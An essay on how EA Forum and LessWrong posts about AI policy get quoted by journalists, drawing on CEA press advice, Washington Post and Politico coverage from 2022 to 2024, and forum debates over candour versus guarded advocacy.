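# Writing about AI policy on the EA Forum and LessWrong when journalists may be reading

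## Two public forums and the press advice of 2022

The EA Forum and LessWrong are discussion websites where people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) publish essays, research notes and comments. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Forum for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. LessWrong began as a site about human reasoning and has become one of the main places for writing about AI. The sites share many writers and readers, and authors often post the same piece on both. Researchers, grantmakers, students and think-tank staff write there, some under pseudonyms. Anyone can read both sites without an account.

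AI policy takes up a noticeable share of this writing. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, put it at roughly 15% of submissions there in April 2025. This is one person's estimate, but he is probably the best placed to make it. Some of the writing argues for or against a particular law, and some is strategic talk, meaning discussion of how to influence policy, such as whom to approach, what to say and whom to fund.

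Posts on both sites read like talk among colleagues, and the people who run the EA Forum encourage this. The EA Forum's *How to use the Forum* assures newcomers that most people overestimate how strict the site is and that unpolished ideas are welcome. It suggests starting with a shortform post, also called a quick take, which is short and informal. Writers often open with an "epistemic status", a line stating how sure they are. Replies arrive within hours and address the author by first name.

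A quick take is nevertheless as public as a full article and can be copied as easily. GreaterWrong, a separate website, displays the posts and comments of both forums. The forecaster Nuño Sempere hosts another version of the EA Forum, with comments and timestamps. *Resources on US policy careers* (2024), a post by Andy Masley, the director of the movement's Washington group, was also released as an episode of the Nonlinear Library, a podcast that turns forum posts into audio. An author who deletes a post may not be able to remove every copy.

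### Advice for the interview

CEA's press advice to its members covered what to do when a reporter emails, calls or turns up at a meeting. In one example that applies directly to policy staff, a journalist attends a local group's event, perhaps unannounced, and some of the people there work in government, where they have to keep a neutral public image and may need approval before they talk to the press. CEA advised members not to give any interview on the spot. They should first find out what the story was and what the reporter had written before, then choose one to three points and rehearse them.

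CEA also explained that conversations with journalists are on the record by default, and that a speaker cannot declare a remark off the record after making it. People outside journalism often get this wrong. CEA thought most people should assume that anything they say before, during or after an interview may appear in the piece, and should say nothing they would not say publicly. An interview can feel intimate, but CEA compared it to a talk on a stage that somebody records and archives indefinitely. CEA did not apply this comparison to forum posts, though it fits them better than it fits interviews.

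In May 2022 Julia Wise of CEA announced a more active approach to the press in *EA will likely get more attention soon* (2022). Wise wrote on behalf of staff at CEA, the Forethought Foundation (a research organisation close to the movement) and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The last of these, a foundation financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, is a large funder of AI safety and AI policy work. The staff expected more coverage as the movement directed more money and as the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out. Wise described CEA's existing advice on journalists as "mostly cautionary" and thought there had been good reasons for it, since press work is worth doing only if it is done well, but that it had also led the movement to miss chances to explain itself. Several organisations were now working with a communications firm, and Wise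 was collecting success stories to offer to reporters.

The advice for ordinary members hardly changed. They should send notable articles to CEA, consult its guide if a journalist wrote to them, and perhaps not answer critics they disagreed with. Wise did not discuss what members wrote on the Forum itself.

A commenter who worked as a journalist endorsed CEA's guide and then described the Forum from a reporter's point of view. Podcasts, public documents and the Forum were all open to the press and quotable, and the commenter said EA was unusually online compared with the other fields they covered. Reporters had far more material than they could digest before a deadline, so they did not depend on a source deciding whether to release scarce information. A hurried journalist would come away with a fleeting impression, and a bad one could pick out quotations that suited the story.

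The journalist therefore asked people in EA to act as guides rather than gatekeepers, supplying the context and history a reporter needs to form a fair picture. The commenter preferred to do this face to face or by video, because emailed answers produce flat quotations and a reporter finds it harder to ignore guidance from someone who has spent an hour talking to them. Even a good guide has limited influence, because editors control much of an article after the reporter files it. The journalist also doubted that silence had ever protected the movement much, since few reporters had yet had a reason to look at it. The journalist expected more to do so, partly because journalists have "a civic duty to write about concentrations of power and money".

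This comment is the most useful part of the 2022 guidance for anyone who writes about policy, because it shows that the risk lies in archived posts rather than interviews. A reporter can fill a story with quotations from those posts without calling anyone, and a writer who has followed all of CEA's advice is no better protected against that. The proposed guide addresses only part of the problem, since it helps a hurried reporter who calls but does little about one who never calls or has already chosen the quotations.

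Other commenters on Wise's post worried about the opposite danger. One said the cautious policy had already done noticeable harm, because when supporters refuse to talk, journalists talk to detractors instead. Another reported that the top three German search results for "longtermism" (the view that the long-run future deserves great moral weight) were all very negative, and that two came from the major publications *Die Zeit* and *Der Spiegel*.

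### The reporter turned away in Blackpool

That worry became a full argument at the end of the year, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's best-known donors. In a Forum post on 3 December, *Revisiting EA's media policy*, Arepo (2022) argued against CEA's "fidelity model", which CEA had set out in 2017. In Arepo's summary of the model, EA ideas are nuanced and reporting often is not, so members should generally avoid the press unless they are qualified to deal with it and sure that the outlet will convey the ideas exactly.

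Arepo had four complaints about the model. First, CEA had supported it only with general anecdotes. Second, if a movement tells its friends not to talk to the press, a larger share of its coverage will come from people it cannot influence. Third, the model treats EA as a finished doctrine that outsiders can only distort, when they might improve it. Fourth, it concentrates attention on a few approved figures, so damage to one of them harms everyone. Arepo did not propose a new policy, but suggested discussing the matter in public, studying how other movements had fared, and trying a looser approach first in languages with few speakers.

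The post's best-known example was the EA Hotel in Blackpool, which let people live there for free while they worked on EA projects. By Arepo's account, a reporter from *The Economist* was excited about the hotel, and Arepo invited him to visit. A friend then cited CEA's policy and urged against the visit, and the residents turned the reporter away at the front door. The article reported that none of the residents was keen to talk, and ended with a neighbouring hotelier complaining about the noise.

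Holly Morgan, the friend, called this "a warped summary of events". In a long reply to Arepo that quoted messages from the time, she wrote that as far as she knew the reporter had never been invited, so there was no invitation to withdraw. She had told him that the hotel was full and its owner away, and had given him the owner's address. Three days later he said he was coming anyway, and the next morning he wrote that his editor wanted the piece that week. The owner eventually spoke to him off the record. Morgan's reasons for caution included a CEA document, her own and her friends' experiences with journalists, the fear that national publicity for free lodging would attract freeloaders, and exhaustion from running three retreats. She was not sure she had made the right call. Arepo amended the post to say that her advice came mostly from experience and that CEA had applied no pressure, but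 kept its conclusion.

With those corrections, the episode is weak evidence about CEA's policy, but it does show that journalists can report a refusal. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, drew the contrary lesson that the larger mistake was entertaining the visit at all. He also thought that MacAskill's publicity campaign that summer had made the FTX coverage worse, because EA was fresh in reporters' minds. Arepo drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that years of steady, mixed coverage would have made the link between EA and FTX less of a novelty.

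Nobody in the thread had good data. Habryka wrote that almost everyone he knew who had accepted such interviews in the past ten years had regretted it, and he compared "don't talk to journalists" to advice against smoking, though he acknowledged that he had probably heard more of the bad cases. Sebastian Schwiecker, who founded a German organisation for effective giving, had spoken to 20 to 30 journalists in three years with only good results, but mostly about charity, which is easier to explain than AI risk. Another user remembered, but could not find, a survey in which people involved in reported events judged about 20% of the coverage substantively accurate, 60% right in its gist with minor errors, and 20% badly false.

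In a comment under Arepo's post, John Maxwell suggested answering reporters' questions in a public thread on the EA Forum or LessWrong. Written answers can be more considered, and a public original discourages misquotation because anyone can check it. Habryka, who distrusted interviews, thought this was a better idea, and that simply posting one's own views would also work. He had done that during the FTX affair, and believed that one or two articles had quoted him. He found the quotations fine.

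So the most prominent opponent of interviews considered forum writing the safer way to reach the press. But he was describing comments written in the middle of a scandal, when any sensible author would expect reporters to be reading, and a commenter on the same page said that many journalists would be following the discussion. His experience is weaker evidence about a quick take on lobbying strategy that its author meant for forty colleagues.

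*How to Talk to Journalists*, a later post by a journalist who covers AI, replies to earlier LessWrong advice that, in the journalist's view, often came down to "Don't." It urges readers to talk to reporters, but to agree before sharing anything on whether they will be named and whether they will be quoted or paraphrased. An interviewee can negotiate both points and change the terms during the call, but someone who has published a post can't, because the words are already public, usually with a name attached. The journalist also reassures nervous interviewees that most of what they let slip is too unimportant to print. This is less reassuring for forum writers, because a remark that interests nobody today will still be searchable if the person who wrote it later takes a government job.

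### Forum rules and career guides

The EA Forum team published its guide to norms on 28 April 2022, about the same time as Wise's post, according to the Forum's *Discussion norms* page. In the version that lists the moderators as of August 2025, the team begins a short list of points that users tend to overlook by reminding them that the site is public and anybody can read what they post there. It does not mention reporters or quotation there. Further down, the team writes that it would rather see an idea presented imperfectly than not at all, and recommends shortform for especially rough ideas. A new writer could reasonably but wrongly assume that shortform is more private.

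The EA Forum releases everything published after 1 December 2022 under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone republish a whole post with credit. For older posts, the team encourages people to ask the author. Short quotation in a news story generally needs no licence, so the change matters more for republishing than for reporting. The Forum also allows pseudonyms and forbids users to reveal the name behind one. *An update to our policies on revealing personal information on the Forum* (Lizka, 2023) explains how moderators weigh the sensitivity of personal details against their relevance. These rules apply to people who post on the site and do not stop a newspaper from working out who somebody is.

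The movement's own advice about posting treated reputation as a concern, though not a prominent one. In *Reasons for and against posting on the EA Forum*, MichaelA (2021) listed six reasons against posting, roughly in order of importance. Possible harm to the writer's reputation came fourth, after the time posting takes and the risks of misleading readers and spreading hazardous information. Overall, MichaelA thought many more people should post.

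Guides to policy careers also encourage people to write online. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* suggests that readers who need to build up their credentials become known, partly by "writing online about AI policy questions". It covers several ways a person's past can affect them later, such as drug use complicating a security clearance or donations tying them to one party, but it doesn't warn that a reporter may quote their posts. ChinaTalk's *Policy*, an early-career guide from a newsletter on China and technology, goes further and calls writing online "the most surefire way to get your first job in policy".

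Contrary advice also circulated among people in EA who worked in Washington, which was to keep a low profile online, blog only under a pseudonym if at all, and remember that an affiliation that is harmless now may not stay so. This advice was more about security clearances and future employers than the press, but the precaution is the same. Once someone has the job, the employer's rules matter more than any guide, and they vary. Roll Call's *Influencer or Hill staffer* (2025) found no official policy on personal posting that covers all House or Senate staff. Each congressional office sets its own, so an aide who wants to comment on LessWrong has to ask their office.

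## Politico and Washington Post reporting, 2022 to 2024

In May 2022 a journalist warned Forum users that the press could quote them. On 17 November, six days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Nitasha Tiku of the *Washington Post* quoted two Forum posts in a long article on Bankman-Fried and effective altruism. In July 2023 she quoted another in a story about AI safety groups at universities. That October, Brendan Bordelon of Politico began a series on the money behind AI policy in Washington. He relied mostly on material other than Forum posts, so careful posting would have done little to change what he wrote.

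### The Post's quotations and their originals

For *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny*, Tiku (2022) interviewed critics of the movement and drew on podcasts, surveys, campaign-finance figures and a Twitter thread by MacAskill. She used the Forum to convey the mood before the collapse, when the movement seemed to have more money than good ideas for spending it.

Nick Beckstead ran the FTX Future Fund, through which Bankman-Fried gave money to EA projects. In May 2022 he wrote on the Forum that some people seemed to think the fund's procedure for approving grants was "roughly 'YOLO #sendit'", internet slang for acting without a second thought. Tiku quoted the sentence correctly, but introduced it by saying that Beckstead had chastised members who expected a blank cheque. In the original post, *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach*, Beckstead's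 next sentence is "This impression isn't accurate", and he then lists the steps a typical grant goes through. Shortly before, he concedes that some grantees may be spending too much and asks readers to report grants they consider mistakes. He seems to have been answering people who feared that the fund was careless, but Tiku's introduction made them sound like people hoping for easy money.

An attentive reader of the *Post* would still gather that Beckstead rejected the description, but most people will remember the slogan, which Beckstead had supplied himself. Forum writers often put the view they are about to rebut in its most vivid form. This makes the argument lively, but it also leaves a quotable sentence under the writer's name that expresses the opposite of what the writer believes.

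Tiku's other quotation did the movement less harm. In December 2021, a poster she did not name had wondered whether EA was suffering from "Too Much Money", so someone inside the movement had raised the problem almost a year before the collapse. Tiku also linked to a Forum post titled *Some important questions for the EA leadership*, apparently to support her statement that leaders faced questions about what they had known.

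Her July 2023 story, *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse*, followed Gabriel Mukobi, who had helped set up a student group on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend). The *Anchorage Daily News* also ran the story. The previous summer, Mukobi had published his plans for the group on LessWrong and the EA Forum in *The Tree of Life*. The plans included a diagram that showed students entering as soil and roots and rising through the trunk into careers.

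Tiku wrote that the group wanted to guard against the "reputational hazards" of a field that some people consider sketchy. She then quoted Mukobi: "we'll prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors." She ended the quotation with a full stop, but Mukobi's sentence continues. He made an exception for asking professors to let the group speak briefly at the start of a class. He also said the group would hold back only until it had "a more solid reputation" and perhaps until relations had improved between people working on alignment and people building more capable systems. The hazard he described was building a public group among people who think alignment isn't worth working on.

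The cut made a temporary tactic look like a standing policy, but a Stanford professor who read the whole sentence would still learn that a student group meant to avoid approaching people like him until it looked more respectable. The word "unaligned" made this worse. On LessWrong it meant roughly "not persuaded that alignment matters", but to a newspaper reader it is likely to sound like the language of a sect. If Mukobi had expected the *Post* to quote him, he could have changed that word without changing the plan.

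On 15 June 2023, about three weeks before the story appeared, Mukobi added a note to the top of the post saying that the group had moved away from some of these plans. Tiku did not mention the change. She also left out the worst lines, in which Mukobi wrote of an introductory session with the audience "captive with free food and books for an hour", and of attaching the group to established Stanford centres to "inherit some of their reputations". Tiku also interviewed him and found him patient and more measured than his mass emails. The interview probably made her portrait of him kinder, but she still used the post.

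In the Forum thread *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, an Open Philanthropy employee wrote that the foundation had spoken with Tiku and appreciated the chance to discuss several points before publication. Another comment consisted of ChatGPT's assessments of the story's tone, which ranged from "primarily skeptical and critical" of EA to balanced overall. Some phrases ChatGPT put in quotation marks, such as "legitimate field", do not appear in the story as the *Anchorage Daily News* printed it.

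### Politico's sources

Politico's European edition covered the subject first, in September 2023, when Laurie Clarke reported on how "Silicon Valley doomers" were shaping the AI plans of Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. A month later Bordelon wrote in passing that researchers affiliated with EA and focused on long-term risks now largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI.

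His own series opened on 13 October 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in such jobs and that Open Philanthropy had, in Bordelon's words, "effectively created in 2022". That year Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require licences for companies working on advanced AI.

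The critics in Bordelon's article worried that the programme's fellows would direct Congress towards existential risk (human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe) and away from present harms such as biased or inaccurate systems. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy and its main funder had financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which licensing might protect from competitors. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the foundation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Levine would not give a current figure for total funding since the first grant, saying it was "in flux", and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's budget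 still came from Open Philanthropy.

Bordelon took these facts from interviews, grants, photographs of a closed Senate meeting and the websites of Horizon and Open Philanthropy. He did not quote any posts from either forum. Horizon listed its fellows and their placements online, so he could have found a fellow who had never opened the EA Forum just as easily.

Two pieces of writing did hurt the people he was covering. One was a Google document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, that described the fellowship as open to candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. Bordelon contrasted this with the assurances that nobody screened for such beliefs, and noted that the wording no longer appeared on Horizon's page. He also included context that helped Horizon, reporting that Open Philanthropy wrote in the document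 that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. The contradiction is weaker than it looks, since being open to people who share an interest does not mean excluding everyone else. But an organisation that removes a sentence from its website should expect a reporter to ask why.

The other was an email that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at the think tank RAND, sent in April 2023 to members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups. It contained a proposal for licensing AI. Alstott said he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". Bordelon obtained the email and printed the request. RAND's spokesman confirmed the contents and said Alstott wanted discretion because the document was not yet final. That is an ordinary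 reason, but in print the request for secrecy was more striking than anything in the proposal. The series is not an argument for moving strategic discussion from the forums into email, since reporters can obtain emails too.

Other outlets soon repeated the story in stronger terms. Fortune (2023) told its newsletter readers that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Bordelon quoted critics who called the arrangement hidden or suspected an attempt to mask it, but he did not use the word "covertly" himself, and much of his evidence was on public websites.

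Bordelon (2023) applied the same scrutiny to the technology industry in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, published on 3 December. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed six AI fellows in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money, and a former Microsoft executive had proposed the programme over dinner. Horizon contributed $150,000 in leftover funds. Bordelon again relied on interviews and statements rather than forum posts. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had called the Horizon placements a conflict of interest in October and said the same of the industry's fellows. The article counts against the theory that Bordelon was interested only in EA.

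Bordelon's story on RAND followed in mid-December. He reported that RAND staff had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI, and that some of their colleagues feared the think tank had become a vehicle for EA's ideas after taking more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. He had obtained audio of an internal meeting where employees raised this concern. Two days later, he told Schreckinger (2023), in the Politico newsletter *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that Open Philanthropy's money made it hard to find Washington researchers who would go on record criticising the focus on existential risk. RAND responded that its funders do not influence its recommendations.

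Rules about forum posts don't protect an institution from its own unhappy staff. This story also remained politically relevant the longest. In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a letter to RAND, posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. A RAND spokesperson had described the think tank's work as initial recommendations for some provisions of the order, but Cruz cited Politico's report that RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts.

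Politico's reporting also sent another journalist to the Forum. In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, a reporter who had recently cited a RAND study on protecting AI models from theft describes reading the Politico article, searching Google and then going through the EA Forum. The reporter found several connections, including that the study's five authors had strong ties to EA. The reporter was using the Forum to find out who belonged to the movement, so the quality of the arguments there hardly mattered.

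On 30 December, Bordelon published *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, about the culture clash between EA's newcomers and established policy staff. It is the harshest of these stories and relies most on unnamed critics. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers spoke to him, some anonymously because they feared losing money from EA-linked funders. One called the movement's arrival "an epic infiltration". Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called EA a cult and thought its members could be recognised by their habit of going by three initials. Bordelon also repeated observers' remarks about a shared house and polyamorous relationships. He included some defence of EA, such as an emailed statement from Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, and an interview with the economist Samuel Hammond, who insisted that EA's members believe what they say about AI.

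This story contains no forum quotation either. Most of its complaints are about how people behaved in offices and meetings. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, said that effective altruists offered abstract arguments about an abstract concern while raising the stakes as high as possible. An anonymous researcher said that frightening claims impress a policymaker for two meetings, after which somebody has to propose something the policymaker can do. Better writing might help with that, but it would have to be a short memo for a Senate office, and few LessWrong posts resemble one.

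### Bad faith or awkward facts

A Forum user who linked to the October story summarised it as suggesting that Open Philanthropy and EA were "extending shadowy tendrils into government policy". One commenter replied that Politico had a history of covering EA in bad faith and held EA's critics to a lower standard than its defenders. As an example, the commenter cited a remark by Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who had mocked the focus on long-term risk as "Terminator, blah blah blah".

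Another user criticized how Bordelon handled Levine's best argument. Levine had written that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and spare small start-ups, whose systems are less dangerous. Bordelon then reported that many AI experts disagreed, and the user complained that he gave no argument for their side. The complaint is nearly right about that passage. But earlier in the story, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, which gave readers a reason to doubt Levine.

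Several people were angry that Bordelon seemed unaware of how much EA's members had written about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. One of them thought a few minutes on Google would have corrected him, but then searched for "effective altruism AI" and found a very negative *Wired* article at the top. Most of the other results on the page were sceptical too. A hurried reporter might do basic research and never reach the Forum's own arguments. Somebody suggested search engine optimisation to address this.

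A more critical member blamed the writing, arguing that the thousands of posts on AI risk were full of jargon and written for people who already accepted the premises. Open Philanthropy's spending and its influence in Congress were facts, the commenter said, however a reporter slanted them. The commenter also predicted that if a journalist opened an account to understand the community and asked awkward questions about AI safety, other users would downvote the questions. Pressed for an example, the commenter asked why funders put so much money into AI safety when the case for it rested on arguments rather than data.

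One of the more balanced replies came from a user who generally disliked sneering criticism of EA but considered the conflict-of-interest point "very reasonable". The user thought, based on public information, that Open Philanthropy had tried not to use the fellows for its staff's private advantage, but that people who trusted the foundation less were not arguing in bad faith. The user guessed, with about 70% confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with other companies and foundations that court Congress, and asked for evidence either way. Nobody supplied any, although Bordelon's December story on the industry's fellows provided part of the comparison.

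The complaints are strongest on tone and selection. Nobody in the discussion showed that Bordelon got the grants or the placements wrong, which were the parts of his reporting that a senator's staff could check.

### The list of January 2024

In January 2024 Evan Gaensbauer, who had taken part in EA since 2011, shared a document on the Forum that listed Politico's articles since 2021 on the technology industry's influence in Washington. He also included articles from other outlets that Bordelon had cited, among them Tiku's story about Stanford. Politico's readers could therefore reach Mukobi's line about unaligned professors in a click or two, even though Bordelon never quoted it.

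A commenter new to AI policy asked what the list was for. They found it funny that journalists imagined EA as a coordinated, "illuminati-like movement", but warned that posting critical articles and speculating about a reporter's next move without explanation would create that impression. Another user could see no legitimate purpose for such a list except preparing a response.

Gaensbauer answered at length that people in EA and AI safety ought to know how Politico portrayed them because policymakers read it, and he was considering a reply of his own. He thought reporters inclined to conspiracy theories would write them regardless of what appeared on the Forum. Some articles had called the Forum the movement's secret platform, although it was public. He believed better reporters were savvy enough to read deep into the comments, where any who wondered about the list could find his explanation.

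Gaensbauer also partly defended Bordelon, who covered technology lobbying in general. He judged Bordelon's reports on EA no more critical than his others and expected him to move on to another Silicon Valley lobby. This was a fair guess about Politico's coverage. A later Politico story linked on the Forum, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described a loosely coordinated campaign against strict AI rules, led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

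Gaensbauer's reply is a good example of writing with journalists in mind, since it gives his reasons plainly and doesn't insult the reporter. The VentureBeat reporter's search suggests that Gaensbauer was right about some journalists. But he gave his reasons only when asked, in a comment, while the list is a separate Google document that anyone can share without the thread. The document opens with a paragraph about who Bordelon is and when he might return to other subjects, and doesn't mention why Gaensbauer compiled the list. Two more sentences there explaining why would have addressed the commenter's worry.

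## The case for caution and the case for openness

Other disputes about what to post are harder to settle than the one over Gaensbauer's list, because people in AI policy disagree about whether plans for approaching officials should be posted publicly at all. Some would keep them private, since a reporter can turn one careless line into a story about a plot. Others think private planning produces worse plans and gives the public a false idea of what the planners believe. Both sides can find support in a detailed LessWrong post by Akash, a researcher, about talking to dozens of congressional staffers in 2023.

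### Akash's meetings in Congress

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Akash and hath, 2023), the LessWrong user hath interviewed Akash, another user, about his trip to Washington that May and June. Akash worked at the time for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, and was helping it answer a federal agency's request for comments on AI accountability. He wanted to know how policymakers would react to licensing the most advanced AI systems. Before the trip, he consulted between 10 and 20 people in AI governance. Most thought the idea important but confusing, and one fairly prominent person told him not to do it. CAIS approved the trip, though Akash described it as his own project. He emailed technology staffers and got about 50 to 70 meetings.

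Akash disclosed that about a tenth of the offices were considering introducing AI legislation or taking a central part in someone else's, and that some staffers had sent him work their offices were drafting. He counted roughly four who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill, one Republican and three Democrats. He had introduced sympathetic staffers to Thomas Larsen, who was setting up an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy. Akash recommended donating to the group, and disclosed that he was Larsen's friend and had helped it in its early stages.

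He was just as open about his mistakes. Staffers kept asking for draft legislation, and he had none. He only started handing out a one-page summary halfway through. He was saddened by rumours that he had acted without consulting anyone, and wished he had circulated a document explaining his reasons and the risks and listing the people he had talked to. He had usually mentioned loss of control over AI among other dangers and rarely made it his main point. He wrote that he would probably emphasise it more next time.

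### How a candid post can do harm

The case for caution starts with the risk that a reporter will quote a sentence without the paragraph around it, as the *Post* did with Beckstead and Mukobi. Akash's dialogue contains several sentences that could be used this way. He thought most of the trip's impact probably came from "figuring out who the allied staffers are" and getting to know them. While arguing that people overestimate how much goes on behind the scenes in Washington, he mentioned "a few sort-of-secret things". A reporter could quote that phrase accurately and leave out the rest of the sentence, in which he doubts that anyone is really in charge. Quoting his remark about loss of control without the words just before it, "I didn't hide it", would be more misleading, because the remark alone looks like an admission of a hidden agenda.

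The argument continues that ordinary lobbying tactics look sinister in print. Trade associations also track which offices are friendly and decide which issues to raise first, but they seldom publish their notes. Newspaper readers therefore compare AI safety advocates' private-sounding notes with other groups' press releases, and the advocates' greater candor makes them look more conspiratorial.

Even a friendly audience can react this way. *Why Talk to Journalists* (2025), by the AI journalist who wrote *How to Talk to Journalists*, encouraged people in AI safety to speak to the press, partly because it is "pretty easy to steer articles". It listed slandering enemies and competitors among sources' reasons for talking, along with a sense of obligation to educate the public. One EA Forum commenter found the post unsettling and called its outlook Machiavellian. The journalist replied that the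 points probably did sound cynical, and agreed that some sources have altruistic motives. A congressional aide would probably also dislike reading that advocates find articles easy to steer.

The third step is that a post could harm the staffers it describes. Akash named none of them, but he gave his employer, the months of the meetings and the party of each of his four best contacts. A determined reporter could ask likely offices whether anyone there had met CAIS. An aide might then have to explain to a chief of staff why an advocate counted them as an ally on human extinction, in a post the aide did not write and cannot edit.

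Authors also do not control the comments on their posts. Under Akash's post, a commenter mentioned an acquaintance in AI safety who had been doing "influence-seeking-in-government" and had quit because the field had so few requests to make of the federal government. The commenter was complaining about a shortage of good proposals, but out of context, the phrase would embarrass anyone who had moved from AI safety into a federal job. Bordelon had reported on such people in Senate offices two months earlier.

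These are risks, and nobody in the thread reported that a journalist had used the post. But on *Nathan Young's Shortform*, a page of quick takes on the EA Forum, one commenter who used to criticise the movement's concern with appearances had partly changed their mind because AI policy had made the movement so public. They wrote, "Optics matter far more than they used to." The commenter was mainly warning against airing quarrels on Twitter, where scandal spreads faster than on the Forum, but that difference matters less when a reporter is already searching for somebody's name.

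### What guarded writing costs

Supporters of openness can point to the same comment thread. The longest criticism came from someone who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 and, by their own account, had done it badly. The commenter thanked Akash for publishing, then asked in disbelief why he had not once mentioned congressional committees or their chairs. The commenter argued that a fifth of the members hold most of the power, while those in the bottom half are the easiest to meet and have staff who are good at making visitors feel heard. This was a serious objection to a project that counted its meetings. Akash agreed that committees were extremely important, explained how a bill passes through them and invited corrections.

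The exchange is decent but not conclusive evidence for openness. The trip had ended months before, and any experienced lobbyist could have made the same point in private. But Akash had consulted people in AI governance before he left, and the vast majority of them had never spoken to a congressional staffer. A public post reached someone who knew Congress in a different way. It also let others learn from his mistakes, which is why LessWrong's editors featured it.

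He wishes he had written down his reasoning, but that supports a narrower conclusion. He would have sent the document to some people in EA, which might have stopped the rumours without putting anything on a public website.

A stronger argument for openness is that guarded writing misleads people. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour made this argument in the harshest terms in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Gabe, 2023). They had met many people who privately wanted to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can) but considered a halt politically impossible. These people advocated something milder and kept quiet about wanting a halt, so that officials would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying because, in their view, hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads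 others to a false conclusion is a lie whatever the intention.

Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company sets out the safeguards it will need as its models become more powerful. Many people in AI safety endorsed these policies far more loudly than they voiced their private view that development should stop. Politicians and others then told Leahy and Gabe that they were in a minority even among people worried about AI. On their account, people who keep quiet because a view seems extreme make it look more extreme, which gives others more reason to keep quiet. Leahy and Gabe admitted that people would lose influence in the short term by being honest, but thought that a group that spoke plainly could gain much more time than any company policy would.

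The most upvoted reply objected to the word "lying". The commenter pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and is dishonest only if they misstate their preference elsewhere. In the same way, a person can want a pause and still support scaling policies. This is the best answer to Leahy and Gabe, though they can still fairly ask advocates not to let people believe that the compromise is the ideal.

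Gabe returned to the subject in *On Lies and Liars*, disappointed by readers who insisted that leaving something out is not lying. One had cited the courtroom oath, which asks a witness for "the whole truth" as well as the truth. That reader may be right about what "lying" means, but courts ask for the whole truth because a witness can deceive a jury without saying anything false.

Frank writers need careful wording as much as cautious ones do. Another user complained that the most popular reply to Leahy and Gabe addressed their wording rather than their argument about whether AI development should stop. The complaint is fair, but Leahy and Gabe invited that reply. They chose an accusation that most readers would reject given the ordinary meaning of its words, which made it easy to discuss the accusation instead of the halt.

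OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, took a position between the two. OliviaJ had once made much the same complaint as Leahy and Gabe, but after moving to Washington felt more sympathy for people who work with government. Talk of lying and cowardice seemed wrong to OliviaJ, who still thought that people who conceal their full beliefs confuse everyone else and make it harder for others to be honest. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* also makes a point about tone that Leahy and Gabe do not. A familiar kind of policy statement, which balances AI's immense potential against its immense risks, can be true in every clause and still mislead readers because it doesn't show how frightened the writer is.

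Akash had felt this pressure himself. He wrote that the culture among AI safety people in Washington discouraged him and his peers from telling others what they believed, rather than what would be well received. He accepted that some of them would lose influence if they were completely direct. But he had half expected staffers to laugh at extinction as science fiction, and instead found them curious and often worried, though he noted that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors. His meetings suggest that advocates overestimated the downsides of candour in 2023, but don't show by how much.

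Private plans can also leak. When RAND's Alstott asked people to keep a proposal off the public internet, Bordelon printed the request. A forum's private messages aren't a safe place for plans either. In *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* (2026), LessWrong's staff wrote that they may delete a user's direct messages if asked, but only after letting the others in the conversation make copies.

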